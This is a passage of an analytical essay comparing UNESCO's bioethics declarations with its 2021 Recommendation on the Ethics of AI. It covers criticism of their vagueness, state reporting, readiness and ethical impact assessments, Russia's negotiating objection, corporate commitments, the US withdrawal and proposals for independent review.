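Some critics of the Bioethics Declaration thought any text negotiated in this way was bound to be vague. In *The Trouble with Universal Declarations*, Benatar (2005) argued that people with different views can agree only on minimal claims, or on wording loose enough for each side to interpret as it likes. Benatar added that a declaration that takes a clear position on a disputed question favours the politically dominant view. Benatar thought the main problem with the draft Bioethics Declaration was that its claims were minimal or vague. Levitt and Zwart (2009) report a similar criticism from a special issue of *Developing World Bioethics*, that the declaration's concepts were too general. Others complained that its principles offered little guidance that was easy to apply in different settings, or that its values needed binding law behind them.

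Critics also complain that the principles have no order of priority. Suppose a hospital wants to share patient records to speed up research on a disease. The principle of sharing the benefits of science favours this, but the principle of privacy counts against it. Article 26 of the Bioethics Declaration states only that each principle is to be considered in the context of the others.

Kopelman (2005), in *The Incompatibility of the United Nations' Goals and Conventionalist Ethical Relativism*, pointed out that the draft did contain one ranking, which placed human rights, dignity and fundamental freedoms above respect for cultural diversity. The draft therefore rejected the view that an action is right whenever a person's culture approves of it, and Kopelman used female genital cutting to show why the rejection matters. The ranking survived into the adopted declaration, and it is a good reply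 where rights conflict with culture. But it does not settle the hospital's problem, which is a conflict between two principles that both have some basis in human rights.

Andorno (2009), who helped draft the declaration as a member of the IBC, defended its most frequently criticised term, human dignity, in *Human dignity and human rights as a common ground*. Andorno accepted that the declaration leaves the term undefined but denied that it is mere rhetoric. On this account, dignity expresses the purpose of the whole system, and human rights turn that purpose into something that courts and governments can use. This explains why an undefined word can still be useful, as it is in many constitutions. The argument helps less with principles such as solidarity or social responsibility, which have less law behind them.

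The AHEG knew of the problem from the start, because the initial paper UNESCO gave it said that existing AI principles did not make clear which should take priority or how to resolve conflicts between them. One of its examples was that developers may need larger datasets to reduce bias, while privacy is a reason to collect less data. The paper also raised the question of how to settle conflicting interpretations of contested concepts, which was adapted from the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt's critique of AI principles.

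The eleven policy areas are the AI Recommendation's main answer to the charge of vagueness, and they make it more specific than the Bioethics Declaration. Under the health chapter, for example, humans should always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. People should be able to tell easily whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system, and to ask for a human instead. Before putting systems that may threaten human rights on the market, developers should test them broadly, in real-world conditions if necessary. Each of these provisions is specific enough for a parliament to turn into law without much guesswork.

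Other provisions are as vague as any in the Bioethics Declaration. Governments should "encourage" many things and "consider" many others. During the negotiation, Singapore objected to similar vagueness in a sentence under which transparency "may also require the sharing of code or datasets" where human rights are seriously threatened. It argued that unless the text indicated who should receive the material, the requirement could infringe privacy and intellectual property and compromise cybersecurity. Delegates kept the sentence, and the adopted version does not name a recipient.

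The policy areas do even less to rank the values and principles. Paragraph 11 acknowledges that these may conflict, and recommends assessing each case in context, with human rights as a limit and the people concerned taking part. This is more helpful than Article 26 of the Bioethics Declaration because it describes a way to reach a decision. But human rights cannot serve as the limit when both sides of a conflict involve them, as in the starting paper's example. A hospital whose diagnostic system works badly for a minority would still have to judge how much more of that group's medical data it may collect to correct the fault.

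## Getting governments to report and act

In 2002 UNESCO tried to find out what had been done to implement the Genome Declaration. It sent out about 2,500 questionnaires and got about 100 back, few of them from states. The request should not have surprised governments, because the General Conference had asked them in 1997 to keep UNESCO informed. In 1999 it also endorsed the IBC's guidelines for implementing the declaration, which the IGBC had approved. A UNESCO foreword written after that session described a wish "on all sides" to see the follow-up system working soon.

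States then refused to report regularly on the Bioethics Declaration, so UNESCO had to look for the declaration's effects itself, most obviously in national law.

### The declaration and national law

UNESCO launched a database of ethics laws and guidelines in March 2007. By July 2012, it linked 638 of them, from 34 countries, to the Bioethics Declaration. Only 57 of these dated from after 2005, the year of the declaration. The other 581 dated from that year or earlier, so the declaration can have prompted few of them, if any.

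The total is large because of how the database matches laws to the declaration. According to *UNESCO Global Ethics Observatory*, an article about the project, users can search by region, country, theme and type of law, and also by "applicability to specific articles" of the declaration. A law from the 1990s that requires doctors to obtain consent therefore counts as a match for the declaration's article on consent. This helps officials see how other countries have handled consent, but a match doesn't show why a parliament passed the law.

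Even the 57 later laws are weak evidence of the declaration's influence. The declaration restated principles that many countries already knew from the Declaration of Helsinki, the Oviedo Convention or their own courts, and a parliament could have taken a rule on consent from any of these. But the count may also miss some influence, because laws often take longer than seven years to prepare and 34 countries are fewer than a fifth of UNESCO's members. When UNESCO's own evaluators reviewed its ethics work, they found laws that matched its principles but could not attribute them to UNESCO.

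Showing influence would require documentary evidence, such as a ministry's drafting notes that name the declaration, or an unusual phrase that appears in the declaration and then in the law. Court rulings can provide such evidence because judges name their sources. In *I.V. v. Bolivia* (2016), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Bolivia responsible after doctors at a public hospital sterilised a woman during a caesarean without her informed consent. The court cited the Bioethics Declaration among the texts it used to work out what informed consent requires.

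The ruling is better evidence than any number of matching laws, but it has limits. Its binding force came from the American Convention on Human Rights, which Bolivia had ratified, and the court also relied on other medical and human rights standards, so it might well have reached the same result without UNESCO. One judgment is also little evidence of what happens in ordinary hospitals. In *The Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Right*, Christian Byk, a French judge, finds a "significant gap" between the proclamation of universal principles and reality, though he accepts that UNESCO contributed a good deal to the principles.

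### Committees and teaching

UNESCO could not make governments report, but it supported those that wanted help, mainly by helping to set up national bioethics committees and supporting the teaching of ethics. The committees advise governments on questions such as organ donation or genetic testing.

UNESCO usually helped countries set up bioethics committees in stages. It first sent people to find out what a country already had and which ministry might house a committee. It then advised on the committee's legal basis and membership. Once the government had appointed the members, UNESCO trained them over several years. It also published guides on founding a committee, running it and educating its members. Togo and Jamaica were among the countries it helped.

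It is easier to credit UNESCO with these results than with a law that matches its declarations, because its staff were directly involved. The results also mattered most in countries that had few bioethics institutions before, since those with long-established committees had less to gain.

The difficulty was keeping the committees running. UNESCO stopped paying its share of the cost, which was mostly travel, advice and training, but the government had to keep paying every year for a secretary, a meeting place and members' travel. These are small sums for a health ministry, but they are easy to cut. A committee can also lapse when its members' terms run out and a new minister does not replace them. It then advises nobody, but it still exists in law and might still be included in a count of national committees.

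UNESCO published a core curriculum in bioethics in 2008. It has 17 units, meant to take at least 30 hours in total, and most of them follow the principles of the Bioethics Declaration. A medical school can adopt it without waiting for parliament, and UNESCO also ran short courses for the teachers. UNESCO can count the courses, but the effect on practice is very hard to measure. A student who learns about consent in the first year of medical school may not treat patients alone until many years later, after much else has shaped how they behave.

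### What UNESCO added for AI

The AI Recommendation came with more ways to follow it up than the bioethics declarations did. In its publicity, UNESCO says the Recommendation's monitoring provisions and two assessment tools set it apart from other instruments. The readiness assessment reviews a country, and the ethical impact assessment reviews a single AI system. Both are separate from the report that UNESCO's Constitution requires from each state.

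| | Periodic report | Readiness assessment | Ethical impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | What a state has done about the AI Recommendation | A country's laws, institutions and capacities | One AI system |
| Who starts it | UNESCO, every four years | A state that wants one | The body buying, building or using the system |
| Who does the work | The government | An independent consultant or research organisation, with a national team | That body, ideally with outside review |
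| Result | A summary for UNESCO's governing bodies | A country report and a roadmap | A record of likely harms and planned safeguards |

UNESCO's Secretariat sends governments guidelines for the periodic report, and they describe their own progress. The Secretariat then summarizes their answers for the Executive Board and the General Conference, which are made up of member states, so governments are in effect reporting to each other.

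If the four-year reporting cycle began when the Recommendation was adopted in 2021, the first round was due in 2025. It is unclear how many states took part, and therefore whether a constitutional duty to report gets a better response than the 2002 questionnaires did. Even a high number would need careful interpretation, because a government that reports an AI strategy might have adopted it without UNESCO.

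### Readiness assessments

UNESCO launched both assessment tools in Prague in December 2022, at its first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI. *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), which the UNESCO Secretariat wrote with more than 20 experts, sets out the method for countries. It covers five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical.

The assessor works through a long questionnaire with help from a national team, whose members come from the government, universities, civil society, companies and UNESCO. Some of the questions are about whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service, whether the national AI strategy has a budget, and whether anyone has checked if the strategy works. The first question is whether the government plans to carry out the AI Recommendation by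 setting up a national AI ethics commission "or through other measures", which is close to the approach UNESCO had taken in bioethics.

Many of the numbers come from public datasets, and the assessor can fill gaps with local data. The assessor then writes a country report, and UNESCO and the government agree on a roadmap of reforms. UNESCO publishes the findings but does not rank countries. This probably makes governments more willing to take part, because they don't risk coming last. But UNESCO also gives up one of its few ways to put pressure on governments, since it cannot fine them.

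Chile was one of the first countries to go through the assessment. According to UNESCO (2025), it found that ministries coordinated poorly on data quality and management, which made it hard for agencies to share information quickly and securely. Chile had no policies on AI and the environment. The assessment also found large gaps in knowledge about governing technology in the public sector, and a lack of information on how technology affected children, women and sexual minorities.

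In 2024 Chile updated its national AI policy, and the government sent Congress a bill to regulate AI. The order of events suggests that the assessment may have had some influence, and UNESCO's direct work with the ministries concerned is stronger evidence of this than a match in a database would be. But the bill sorts AI systems by level of risk, much as the European Union's AI Act does, and the AI Recommendation has no such tiers. Chile therefore appears to have taken at least part of the bill's design from Europe.

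Findings from other countries often concern capacity more than ethics. In South Africa, 15 per cent of the population had basic computer skills, against a global average of about 44 per cent. Kenya's assessment found that 17 per cent of people in rural areas were connected to the internet, compared with 44 per cent in urban areas, and that most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi. Indonesia spent 0.2 per cent of its national income on research and development. A statistics office could have supplied most of these figures, so the assessment is perhaps more useful for showing them to the people who write AI policy than for collecting them.

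Senegal's assessment shows how a lack of capacity can become an ethical problem. Farming and environmental models trained only on data from urban, French-speaking areas did not work well in rural areas or in local languages, so they were less reliable for the farmers who might have gained most from them.

By November 2025, UNESCO counted more than 70 countries with readiness assessments under way. That is over a third of its members, and about twice the number its database had linked to the Bioethics Declaration. The figure does not show how many assessments were finished or how many laws followed from them.

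Some governments name the AI Recommendation as a source. iMOVE's *Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an account of a meeting on good practice, reports that Gabriel Ariza Cera of Colombia's National Commission for UNESCO explained how his country had already built the text into its strategies and policies. This statement at least connects national policy to the Recommendation, which the bioethics database could not do. But a National Commission is its country's link to UNESCO, so it has an obvious interest in finding such connections.

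An independent evaluation would face another problem, because countries choose whether to be assessed. A government that asks UNESCO to examine its AI policy was probably already planning to act on AI, so comparing it with a government that never asked would make the assessments look more effective than they are. It would be fairer to compare countries that volunteered and were assessed early with countries that volunteered and were assessed later.

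Money also affects which countries take part. UNESCO adapts each assessment to the budget available, and much of the money comes from a few donors. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, has paid for projects in 15 countries and Japan for projects in 24, while a European Commission project covers 18. If no country is counted twice, these three donors support projects in 57 of the about 70 countries taking part. The bioethics committees had trouble when outside help stopped, and a roadmap for AI could easily run into the same problem if the ministry has no money of its own to carry it out.

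### Ethical impact assessments

A country can score well on readiness and still buy a bad system. Suppose a welfare ministry wants software that picks out benefit claims for fraud checks. In an ethical impact assessment, the ministry would first consider what the software is for, whether the job needs AI, and whom the software might affect. It would then go through the principles of the AI Recommendation one at a time. Under fairness, for instance, it would have to consider whether the software flags disabled claimants more often than others, how serious that would be for them, and what the ministry could do about it.

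In a flyer, UNESCO justifies the two tools on the grounds that governments cannot write a rule for every aspect of AI without stifling innovation. A method for asking questions can be applied to a system that no legislator foresaw, but the answers may have no consequences. An ethics committee for medical research can refuse to approve a trial, whereas a ministry can complete an ethical impact assessment, record a serious risk and go ahead, unless national law forbids it. By the time the ministry's staff fill in the form, they may also be keen to get the software running.

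UNESCO has less experience with this tool than with readiness assessments. The European Commission's project is piloting both.

### Russia's objection

During the 2021 negotiation, Russia objected to the paragraphs providing for these tools and wanted both tools to be available only "upon request". It also argued that the section on monitoring put too much emphasis on evaluation, which it did not consider UNESCO's job, and that a section this long was premature for such a new subject. The chair declined to open the paragraphs to new amendments because Russia had not submitted its amendments in time. UNESCO's rapporteur recorded the objection in the meeting's report.

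Many other delegations disagreed, saying that developing methods and building countries' capacities was normal UNESCO work. They also pointed out that the text already said "interested Member States". UNESCO's Assistant Director-General added that the tools were practical help and that earlier UNESCO instruments offered many precedents for them.

The reply was right about the text, but it conceded most of what Russia wanted. If UNESCO assesses only interested states, a government that uses AI to watch its critics can decline a readiness assessment, and UNESCO has no other way to investigate it.

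### Companies and the United States

AI companies are not members of UNESCO and do not have to report to it. The AI Recommendation still says that they, like governments, should have procedures to identify and prevent harm to human rights and to account for how they deal with it. More often, though, it addresses companies through governments. For example, it says states should encourage companies to give scientists access to their data for research, especially in poorer countries.

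Companies can also sign up voluntarily. In February 2024, eight companies, including Microsoft, Lenovo and Salesforce, agreed with UNESCO to apply the AI Recommendation's principles in their work. Customers and journalists can quote the agreement if a company falls short, but a company that regrets signing can ignore it with few consequences.

Public purchasing gives governments more leverage. The readiness assessment has a section on procurement laws. A government could refuse to buy an AI system until the seller supplies the information needed for an ethical impact assessment, such as test results for different groups of users. A company that ignores a UNESCO principle might still provide this information to win a large contract. Small countries have less bargaining power, particularly since, as UNESCO notes, a handful of firms in a few countries dominate the business.

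Many of those firms are American, and the United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. It rejoined in July 2023 but announced in July 2025 that it would withdraw again, and under UNESCO's Constitution a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after the notice. In late September 2026, 环球网's *美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026), a Chinese news report on a different American withdrawal, still listed UNESCO among the bodies that Washington had said it would leave.

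After that date the United States will no longer have to report to UNESCO on AI. The direct loss is modest, because there was never a penalty for failing to report and American companies will still have to meet the rules of any country where they sell. UNESCO will also lose the roughly 8 per cent of its budget that the United States provides, and will probably depend more on donors for work such as the readiness assessments.

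UNESCO held its fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Riyadh that same September, with Saudi Arabia as co-host. The forum brings together officials, companies and researchers but cannot bind any of them. Its one use in checking what governments do has been a peer review of readiness assessments at the previous forum, in 2025. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reports that UNESCO's deputy director-general, Asa Regner, told the opening session that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI. The head of the Saudi data and AI authority, Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi, called for common principles that each country would adapt to its own priorities and culture. The AI Recommendation allows such adaptation only if human rights take precedence, and governments reviewing one another may not press that point.

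### Independent review or consensus

The lawyer Allyn Taylor argued soon after the Genome Declaration that UNESCO needed independent review of what states did about it. A government that reports on itself tends to describe its laws and leave out its failures, and other governments have reasons not to criticize it. Under the UN's human rights treaties, committees of independent experts question each state, often using critical reports from local campaigners. UNESCO has never given the IBC or COMEST, its own expert committees, the power to examine a country in this way.

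Andorno and Henk ten Have, who directed UNESCO's ethics division when states adopted the Bioethics Declaration, put more weight on consensus. In their view, a text that every government has accepted carries moral authority even without enforcement, because a government that ignores it is breaking its word. The principles can gradually gain legal weight as parliaments borrow them, judges cite them and states perhaps write them into a treaty. On this account, it is a mistake to judge a declaration by whether it works like a statute in its first few years.

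The Bolivian case gives this view some support, since an international court used the Bioethics Declaration eleven years after its adoption. But the argument from consensus depends on somebody noticing when a government doesn't do what it agreed to do. After the Genome Declaration, hardly anyone replied to UNESCO's questions, and after the Bioethics Declaration, states would not agree to regular questions. A government also risks less by joining a consensus when it knows that nobody will check, which may be partly why all three texts passed by acclamation.

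The two positions are compatible, and readiness assessments already combine a little of each. An independent assessor carries them out, and the government's agreement gives the findings some authority within the country. Taylor's proposal would add reviews of states that have not asked for one. UNESCO could start with the four-yearly reports that states already have to submit, by letting COMEST comment on them publicly and take evidence from people outside government. This would not require a treaty, but the same governments that turned down regular reporting in bioethics would have to consent.
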